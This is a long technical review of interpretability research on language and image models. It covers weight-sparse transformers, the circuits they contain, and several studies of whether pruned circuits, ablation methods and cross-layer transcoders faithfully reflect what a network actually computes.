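But testing a neuron's whole range of activation doesn't replace testing it on other datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. In any one dataset, the token's count rose or fell steadily across all five groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. QNLI and Wiki both come from Wikipedia, yet fewer than half of the trends in QNLI also appeared in the same direction in Wiki. Still,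 1.9 percent is about four times the share expected if trends in the four datasets were unrelated, so some directions seem to keep their meaning. The tokens with the most lasting trends were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are".

A comparison with random directions instead tests whether the method would have found a meaning in any direction. This comparison would have cast doubt on the song-title description even if Quora had been the only dataset available.

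Interventions test what a unit does, which a list of top inputs can't show. In one autoencoder from the October 2026 study, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times and would have received different names. Yet after phrases such as "The committee's primary", adding either feature's decoder direction to the model's residual stream raised the score of "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses interventions to produce descriptions of features. The method gives an image model a blank white picture, turns up one feature, and has a language model describe the result, so the description doesn't depend on a choice of top images.

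Interventions can also create illusions, and their results depend on the inputs. Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in the "say a capital" group on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of them, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This establishes the neuron's role in questions about state capitals, but it would take a separate test to learn what the neuron does in a novel or a legal contract.

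## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits and shared nodes

SoLU and the eight-neuron layers of Korznikov and colleagues limit how many neurons are strongly active but leave each neuron connected to every entry of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. They trained small transformers at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and isolated the part of the network that performs each of 20 simple tasks. For one task, they used their account of the mechanism to correctly predict mistakes the network would make on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

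### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and they learned to predict Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough to replace one of those kept. Training started with a dense network, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training.

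A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many entries uses up scarce connections, so training should favour storing each concept in a few entries. The researchers also restricted activations, though less severely, allowing up to a quarter of the values to be nonzero at most points in the network.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser worsened its predictions but made its circuits smaller. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its predictions and its circuits. The wider model has more neurons, each with fewer connections.

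### Pruning the network to one task

Each task is to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. A circuit for the task consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. For example, a neuron that reads one entry of the residual stream and writes one entry makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

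To find the circuit, the researchers give every node a mask, a learned number that a step function turns into 1 (keep the node) or 0 (delete it). A deleted node stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. They train the masks, but not the weights, to reduce both task error and the number of nodes kept. The step function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target is usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

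On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity.

Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from measuring size in edges. A dense model has almost every possible edge, so its circuits would have more edges even with the same number of nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from an image transformer after training, and compared the circuits used to decide whether a picture belongs to a given class. The circuits had about three times fewer weights than the dense model's after 70 percent pruning and nine times fewer after 90 percent, but slightly more nodes, so whether they were smaller depended on the measure.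 Even in the dense model, an average circuit contained 15 percent of the 74,160 nodes.

Unlike Zhang's models, the language models were trained under the constraint, and they still have an advantage when circuit size is measured in nodes. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes at the same task loss. On the third, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin. Drori also argues that the pruning method can produce circuits whose computation differs from the original model's.

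### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The first closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to double quotes and another to single quotes. The layer combines them into two signals, which it writes to separate entries of the residual stream:

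| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |
| Other tokens | Near zero | Near zero |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value. Its query is roughly the same positive number at every position, so the head attends to the opening quote and not to the text in between. It copies the type signal to the current token, where a positive signal favours a closing double quote and a negative one favours a closing single quote.

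The researchers also checked parts of this account on ordinary code outside the task. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore captures about four-fifths of the query's contribution.

The head's output also kept its meaning on ordinary code. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this head as an especially clean example, and say some of the circuit's other nodes have additional meanings outside the task.

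### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [5, 3] needs one, while a nested list such as 5, 3 needs two, which the model writes as a single token. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The token for an open bracket activates an open-bracket detector in one of the second circuit's attention heads.
2. This head's query is almost zero, so it gives every earlier token the same weight. Its output is the average of the detector over the whole context, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
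3. A later head uses the depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes nothing to the output. When the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention. When the depth is high, the head attends to the tokens and writes a signal for two closing brackets.

Step 2 computes an average, though the task requires a count. The table shows the consequences using invented numbers. The detector is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. The later head multiplies the average *a* by 200 and compares the result with a sink of 15, so its signal strength is 1/(1 + exp(15 − 200*a*)).

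| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Signal for two brackets | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray open bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.73 | Two brackets, wrong |

The long nested list has the same average as the short flat one, so the later head cannot tell them apart.

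### The predicted mistakes

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the complete model, not just the pruned circuit. When they lengthened a nested list, the depth signal weakened and the model eventually closed the list with a single bracket. The model's errors closely followed the strength of the signal. To test the other prediction, they put a comment ending in an open bracket before a flat list of five numbers, and the model closed the list with two brackets.

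This is the strongest evidence among the cases so far that knowing a mechanism can let people predict behaviour. The researchers used a short description of the circuit to predict the model's output on new kinds of input, including which error each change would cause. A tester who knew nothing about the circuit might well have tried long lists, but would have had less reason to expect a comment to cause the opposite mistake.

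The prediction also depended on knowing both whether a signal was present and how strong it was. Someone who had labelled the depth entry "active inside nested lists" would have had no reason to expect it to weaken as the list grew.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. This doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets in the same way, because any method that averages over the context could fail on long lists, as could some other methods.

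The account of the circuit is also simplified. The researchers removed a head in the next layer that strengthens the depth signal, and scaled up the original signal to compensate. To check that the head was redundant, they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the original signal plus a constant. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They warn that merging nodes in this way can hide superposition, but they think it is harmless here.

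### Edges that lead elsewhere

The third circuit tracks the type of a variable. A program sets a variable named "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and many tokens later the model must choose between ".add", which suits a set, and "+=", which suits a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that holds its initial value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type from it.

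Gao and colleagues consider this explanation partial. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), notes that even partial explanations of the harder circuits help predict the models' behaviour.

The researchers hope people will eventually be able to trace circuits through the weights alone, without choosing a task first. That would be easier if each component had few connections, so they counted the edges between the components they had explained and the rest of the network.

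| Circuit | Components explained | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

A person could plausibly follow all 41 edges of the string circuit. The bracket circuit is much harder to follow because its short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task, and think the same may be true of the variable circuit.

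Many of these edges exist because the nodes also take part in other tasks. In the more complex circuits, a concept is often still spread over several such nodes, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may help the network, or that much wider models would avoid it.

The researchers tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values, "on" and "off", in which case an explanation would not have to account for how strongly the node activates. Among models of the same total size, this worked better in those with more nonzero weights, but their circuits were also larger, so the sparsest models are not the easiest to describe in every respect. Some nodes with more than two values are still understandable. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list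 and inside a nested list.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make them as efficient as dense ones. They consider the method impractical for the most capable models and hope to build sparse models roughly as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

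The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them at every layer. They then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The tests suggest that the dense model stores related information. They are weak evidence that dense and sparse models develop the same circuits on their own, because training had pushed these two models to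 correspond.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a dense model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate a dense weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs, that researchers can ablate like neurons. When they replaced one matrix at a time, in models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits generally needed fewer edges than circuits built from transcoder features to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of a small GPT-2 model, the errors accumulated, so they had to retrain the nonzero entries.

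### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what its weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single nonzero weight has one short description that holds across all the text a model handles. The description only has to identify the tokens on which removing the weight changes the model's predictions.

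The researchers set one MLP weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing those positions and writes a short Python function to predict where the weight matters. One such function returns true on the words "import" and "from". The language model writes 100 candidates for each weight, and the researchers keep the one with the best score.

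To score a description, they remove the weight and then restore it at selected positions only. Write L₀ for the original loss and L₁ for the loss without the weight. L_in is the loss when they restore the weight only where the description is true, and L_out is the loss when they restore it only where the description is false. The two scores are

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

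Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and the description is "the token is a digit". Restoring the weight only on digits lowers the loss to 2.3401, which undoes 90 percent of the increase, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere except on digits lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75.

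Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim introduced the inverse to catch descriptions that are too broad, but it seems to add little. If the weight's effects at different positions simply add up, recovery and inverse always sum to 1. Their published examples come close, with pairs such as 0.27 and 0.73, or 0.34 and 0.65. Even a description that is true everywhere would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A separate limit rules it out by rejecting any description that is true at more than half of all positions. Under that limit, a description that picks positions at random would score at most about 0.5 on average.

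### How many descriptions hold on new text

A description may fit only the text it was based on, so the researchers retested each one on ten other samples from the same source. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its average score on those samples is at least 0.75 and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. They tested the Python model trained by Gao and colleagues, Drori's two kinds of story model, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on the Pile.

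| Model | Passes on the original text (%) | Passes on one new sample (%) | Robustly interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

All the percentages refer to nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. On the original text, the sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's, but under the strictest test it is more than six times as high. Most of the dense models' apparent successes therefore came from chance features of the text.

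Even in the sparse models, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Many of them have almost no measurable effect, which makes any description of them hard to verify. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass. Dense models have very few such weights, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also compared weights with effects of similar size and report that sparse models still do better.

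Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rates could be too low, because short tests on nearby tokens can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

A description's score also depends on how much of the text it can refer to. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best description of this weight scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight tokens.

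Individual weights can also reveal distinctions missing from a neuron's label. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". The researchers examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise its activation on speech verbs, three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Not all of these descriptions pass the test individually, so this account of the neuron is partly interpretation.

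These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The researchers also did not test them on a different kind of text, the change that exposed the illusion in BERT. The descriptions rarely refer to more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none refers to anything tracked across the whole prompt. The bracket circuit depends on an average over the whole context, so a reader with a correct description of this kind for every weight in it might still not foresee that a long list would cause the model to make a mistake.

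## Pruned circuits that match the output but not the computation

Gao and colleagues found their small circuits by training masks to choose which nodes to keep. With thousands of nodes to choose from, such a search may find a set that performs the task in a way the full model never does. There was already reason to suspect this, because similar searches had found subnetworks that did well on image tasks inside networks with random weights. Drori had reproduced most of the small circuits in two-layer story models, and in February 2026 tested whether the circuits compute what the original models compute.

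### A circuit for a nonsense task

In the simplest of Drori's tasks, the model continues a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. About 10 nodes are enough for this task. Drori then changed the target words to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Ordinary text does not follow this rule, so learning it would not have helped the model predict its training text. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a geometric mean probability above 95 percent for the target word.

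The model does distinguish male from female names, so the search only had to find nodes that happened to link this distinction to two arbitrary words. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and its success at the task does not mean that the model has a mechanism for it.

The circuits for real tasks had faults too. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit kept none of this head's query or key entries, so the head gave every token the same weight. The circuit still worked because the value entries it kept were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens contained little except the name. Someone reading this circuit would miss that the original model attends specifically to the name.

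Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to, because a node's activation depends on earlier nodes and most of those had been set to zero. One node was active on male names in the original model and on female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements, but only after pruning. A label for either node based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong for the original model.

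### Two rules that fit the same prompts

In another of Drori's tasks, the prompt names two people, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct continuation is the pronoun for the first person. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

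| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The larger of Drori's models gave the correct pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 on mixed prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times, with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second rule would.

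A researcher who described one of those circuits accurately would predict the wrong pronoun on prompts that the model usually gets right. All the runs used the same settings, so the kind of circuit the researcher saw would depend on chance.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a general form of this problem. A model has strong circuit non-uniqueness if two circuits with little overlap both preserve its performance on a task to within a fixed tolerance. We then can't tell which circuit describes the model by testing more prompts from the same task.

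### How layer normalization amplifies the remaining nodes

Pruned circuits can be so small partly because LayerNorm rescales every vector to a fixed size. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 to the signal for the correct word, and the rest of the vector is at right angles to this signal. The table uses invented numbers, rescales each vector to length one, and leaves out centring and the learned scale.

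| | Signal for the correct word | Other activity | Divisor | Signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| Circuit with 2 of the 20 nodes | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Same circuit, full model's divisor | 1 | 2 | 31.6 | 0.03 |

The circuit has a tenth of the original signal. But pruning has also removed most of the other activity, so the normalization divisor is much smaller and the signal comes out stronger than in the full model. The extra LayerNorm in the SoLU models enlarged weak activations in the same way.

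Drori confirmed that pruning shrinks the vector entering the final LayerNorm. To prevent LayerNorm from amplifying the smaller vector, Drori ran the original model on each input, recorded its LayerNorm divisors and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Fixing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. The larger model's circuits did better on same-gender prompts, but a smaller model's circuits did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and thinks luck in those settings may explain the difference.

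### What the tests leave standing

Drori's conclusion is about the pruning method and has little bearing on whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand. Some evidence for sparse training does not depend on pruning. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions of single weights, without searching for circuits, Drori's sparse story model did better than the dense one. Gao and colleagues also checked their predictions about brackets on the complete model, so those predictions hold regardless of how they found the circuit.

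The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is more doubtful because it comes entirely from pruning. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Drori's settings may have made the faults worse. Gao and colleagues fixed deleted nodes at their average activation, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The tests therefore do not show how often the circuits published by Gao and colleagues have the same faults.

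A good measure of faithfulness is also hard to find. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one alone raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects they act like a constant offset that keeps activations in their normal range. If so, leaving them out would not make an explanation wrong.

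### What to put in place of a deleted node

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and each choice has drawbacks. Zero may be a value the node never takes. An average can be unrealistic too. In the string circuit, for instance, the positive and negative quote-type signals could average to near zero, which normally means there is no string. Resample ablation uses the node's activation on another input, which is realistic but may carry misleading information, such as the wrong type of quote. Optimal ablation uses a constant trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

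*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these choices by testing whether a circuit reproduces a model's mistakes. One test used a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The table shows how often the circuit gave the same name as the full model.

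| Ablation | Agreement when GPT-2 is right (%) | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| Resample | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| Optimal | 100.0 | 10.0 |

With mean ablation, the circuit scores 0.956 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it preserves GPT-2's average performance. Yet it gives the right answer on most of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, so it reproduces fewer of GPT-2's mistakes than random guessing between the two names would. This has little effect on the average because mistakes are rare. GPT-2 made 225 in one set of 26,000 prompts.

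Even when the researchers chose circuits to match the model's output instead of the correct answer, the circuits still did worse on the model's mistakes than on its correct answers. On other tasks, some of this gap arose because mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small change can reverse. But on the task with names, every circuit the researchers tested still did worse on mistakes than on equally close correct answers.

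Li Zhang and colleagues traced the missing computation to parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. They made 63 additions to the circuit, each restoring an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75 percent of GPT-2's mistakes, up from 14 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains well how GPT-2 succeeds at the task, but it doesn't reliably predict when GPT-2 will fail.

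Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This method, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the quote-type signal carries only the type of quote, replacing it with the signal from any other string that opens with the same type should not change the output.

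Causal scrubbing would also show that the second pronoun rule doesn't explain the full model. The first name is irrelevant under that rule, so the test would swap in activations from prompts with a different first name, and the full model's answer would often change. Drori considers the method promising but possibly too strict.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Another weakness of the usual test is that it deletes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose a circuit leaves out two nodes, one that raises the score of the correct word by 3 and one that lowers it by 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant, but deleting either one alone changes the score by 3. In a large network, a search can find many sets of important nodes whose effects cancel out.

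The proposed remedy is to delete the left-out nodes in many combinations and require the output to stay the same each time. In the example, deleting each node with a probability of one half would reveal the problem in half the trials. But random deletion can miss rarer failures. If the output changes only when ten particular nodes are absent and ten others are present, random deletion will produce that combination about once in a million trials. An adversarial test instead uses optimisation to search for the combination that changes the output most.

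Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this idea into a method that splits each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple components. They train the components so that only a few matter on any one input and the others can be partly or wholly removed, in any combination, without much effect on the output. The method chooses these combinations adversarially, whereas an earlier version sampled them at random.

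An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, because it could break even a correct account by combining tiny, random effects differently for each input. The adversary must therefore use the same pattern of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In a small demonstration, they used the components to edit by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, and they describe the results as predictable. The work suggests that a stricter ablation test is practical at this scale, but it does not show whether weight-sparse models would still have smaller circuits under that test.

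### Controls in a study of pruned image transformers

Siyu Zhang ran into several of the same faults when comparing the circuits of dense and pruned image transformers, and designed controls for them. Zhang searched for circuits that reproduce the model's own decision on whether an image belongs to a class, instead of the correct label, because training on labels can produce circuits for rules the model does not follow, as in Drori's nonsense task. In one check, circuits using 19 percent of the dense model's nodes learned to label images of an unrelated class as the target class with 92.9 percent accuracy. With random labels, which follow no rule, accuracy stayed near chance.

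To limit amplification, Zhang made every LayerNorm in the pruned network divide by a number at least as large as the one it used in the full model on the same image. Zhang had first tried using the full model's exact divisor, as Drori had done, but this made the search unstable, and nine of the circuits shrank to nothing.

Zhang also compared circuits only when they matched their models' outputs equally well, because a less accurate circuit can be smaller. Zhang measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a model assigns 10 percent of images to a class and a circuit assigns none, they agree on 90 percent of images, but kappa is 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until they matched it.

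Pruning lowers accuracy, so researchers usually train a pruned model further, a step called finetuning. Finetuning changes a model even without pruning, so the study included a dense model that received the same finetuning, to separate the effects of the two steps.

### More modular weights, no smaller circuits

Pruning did make the weights more modular, so the units split more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. To measure this, Zhang divided each MLP into groups and added up the share of each group's connections that led outside it. The modularity gap is how far this total falls below the total for a copy of the MLP with its weights shuffled.

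| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Modularity gap | Average circuit (% of nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7 | 0.27 | 15.0 |
| 70% of weights removed, finetuned | 80.4 | 0.54 | 15.8 |
| 90% of weights removed, finetuned | 61.5 | 1.03 | 15.8 |

The gap doubled and then almost doubled again, but the circuits grew slightly. They grew by between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points across these two pruned models and two others that had learned to imitate the dense model. Finetuning explains only part of this growth. In a separate comparison, finetuning the dense model enlarged its circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning to 70 percent added another 0.58.

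Someone judging the network by its weights would therefore have wrongly expected simpler decisions. Much of the added modularity comes from the positions of the zero weights. The gap in modularity between the 70 percent model and its shuffled copies was 0.33 instead of 0.54 when Zhang kept the zeros in place.

The increase in circuit size is small and depends on the method. When Zhang measured circuits for 20 classes without the limit on LayerNorm, the pruned models' circuits appeared slightly smaller than the dense model's, though the difference could have been due to chance. The order of the training images mattered more. For one model with 90 percent of its weights removed, the increase was 1.46 points when the images were shuffled but 6.1 points when all the images of the class came first. There is good evidence that pruning does not make these circuits smaller, but weaker evidence about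 how much larger it makes them.

Two searches with the same image order also produced circuits of similar size, but only about 65 percent of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Zhang therefore compared the circuits' sizes, not which nodes they contained.

### The restoration test

A circuit, whatever its size, is of little interest unless its class depends on it. To test whether it does, Zhang removed 70 percent of the dense model's weights without finetuning, then restored some of them to their original values. If a circuit contains the weights its class depends on, restoring that circuit should repair most of the damage to the class.

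For the class "American alligator", pruning lowered accuracy from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring weights in the class's own circuit returned it to 92 percent. Across all 100 classes, this repair undid 93 percent of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42 percent. In a stricter check, Zhang matched the restored weights by layer and by the score the pruning method gave them. Restoring weights in the class's own circuit then undid 94 percent of the damage, compared with 8 percent for weights outside it.

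This is stronger evidence than the usual ablation tests because the search for the circuits never used the damaged model. But it shows only where the important weights are. An average circuit has about 11,000 nodes, and the study does not explain what they compute.

### Pruning after training and training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues reported small circuits in models that were sparse during training, not only afterwards, so their findings don't necessarily contradict Zhang's result. Zhang suggests that a network trained under such a limit can organise its computation around having few connections. Pruning instead removes connections from a computation that developed without the limit, and neither pruning method in the study favours weights that serve a single class.

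The studies also use different kinds of data, tasks and controls. Isolating the effect of sparse training would require training Zhang's image transformer from scratch with sparse weights and extracting its circuits with the same controls, which Zhang did not do. For now, the results show that having few weights does not by itself make a network's circuits simpler.

### Transcoders that skip a step

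Circuits built from transcoders can also match a network's output while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The same list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 percent of the training examples. The transcoder learned a single feature for that whole list, although the network computes each position separately. Training rewards sparse activations, and using one feature instead of three made them sparser.

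A cross-layer transcoder allows more of these shortcuts because each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests one on a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew the true mechanism.

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

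ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a differs from b, exactly one of the first two neurons equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds up all four neurons, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the final answer. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. Researchers can detect the difference by blocking the connection between the layers, which stops the network from computing the answer. The transcoder's circuit has no such connection.

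The training objective favours this shortcut. It penalises active features, and a feature that is already active in the first layer can write to later layers with little added penalty. In some versions the penalty also grows with the length of a feature's output vectors, but it treats the vectors for all layers as one long vector. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then adds 2 to the penalty, while four separate features that each write to one layer would add 4.

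Real language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. With a separate transcoder trained for each layer, the number of active features was similar across layers.

The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, recites the word "sell" in a common software licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation. The layer-by-layer version also found general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing those features altered the verb's form in both the real licence and an invented one. This favours the layer-by-layer explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the evidence is weaker than in the hand-built network.

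Lange argues that an explanation can correctly predict a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs and still be unfaithful. Such an explanation would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of changing something inside the network.

### Sparse weight decomposition

The method of Yan and colleagues, sparse weight decomposition, stays closer to the original network because it does not train a separate one to imitate a layer. If A and B are the two sparse matrices that replace a weight matrix W, and h is the input vector, the layer's output becomes

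hW ≈ hAB = z₁B₁ + z₂B₂ + … + z_mB_m.

Unit *i* calculates a single number, z_i, from a few entries of h, using column *i* of A. It then changes a few entries of the output by adding z_i B_i, where B_i is row *i* of B. Replacing z_i with its average does not change what the other units add.

Yan and colleagues find a circuit by estimating each unit's effect on a task, ranking the units and keeping those at the top. They do not train masks on the task, so they have less opportunity to find an accidental combination of nodes. They test the circuits on new prompts. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated one set of tests with zeros in place of averages.

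To find out why these circuits needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoder features, the researchers also tried two ways of splitting one GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices whose product equals it exactly. Both led to circuits with more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros, not the splitting. These exact splits also show that the weights alone do not determine the units, because many different sets of units add up to the same matrix. Researchers have to choose among them by another standard, such as sparsity.

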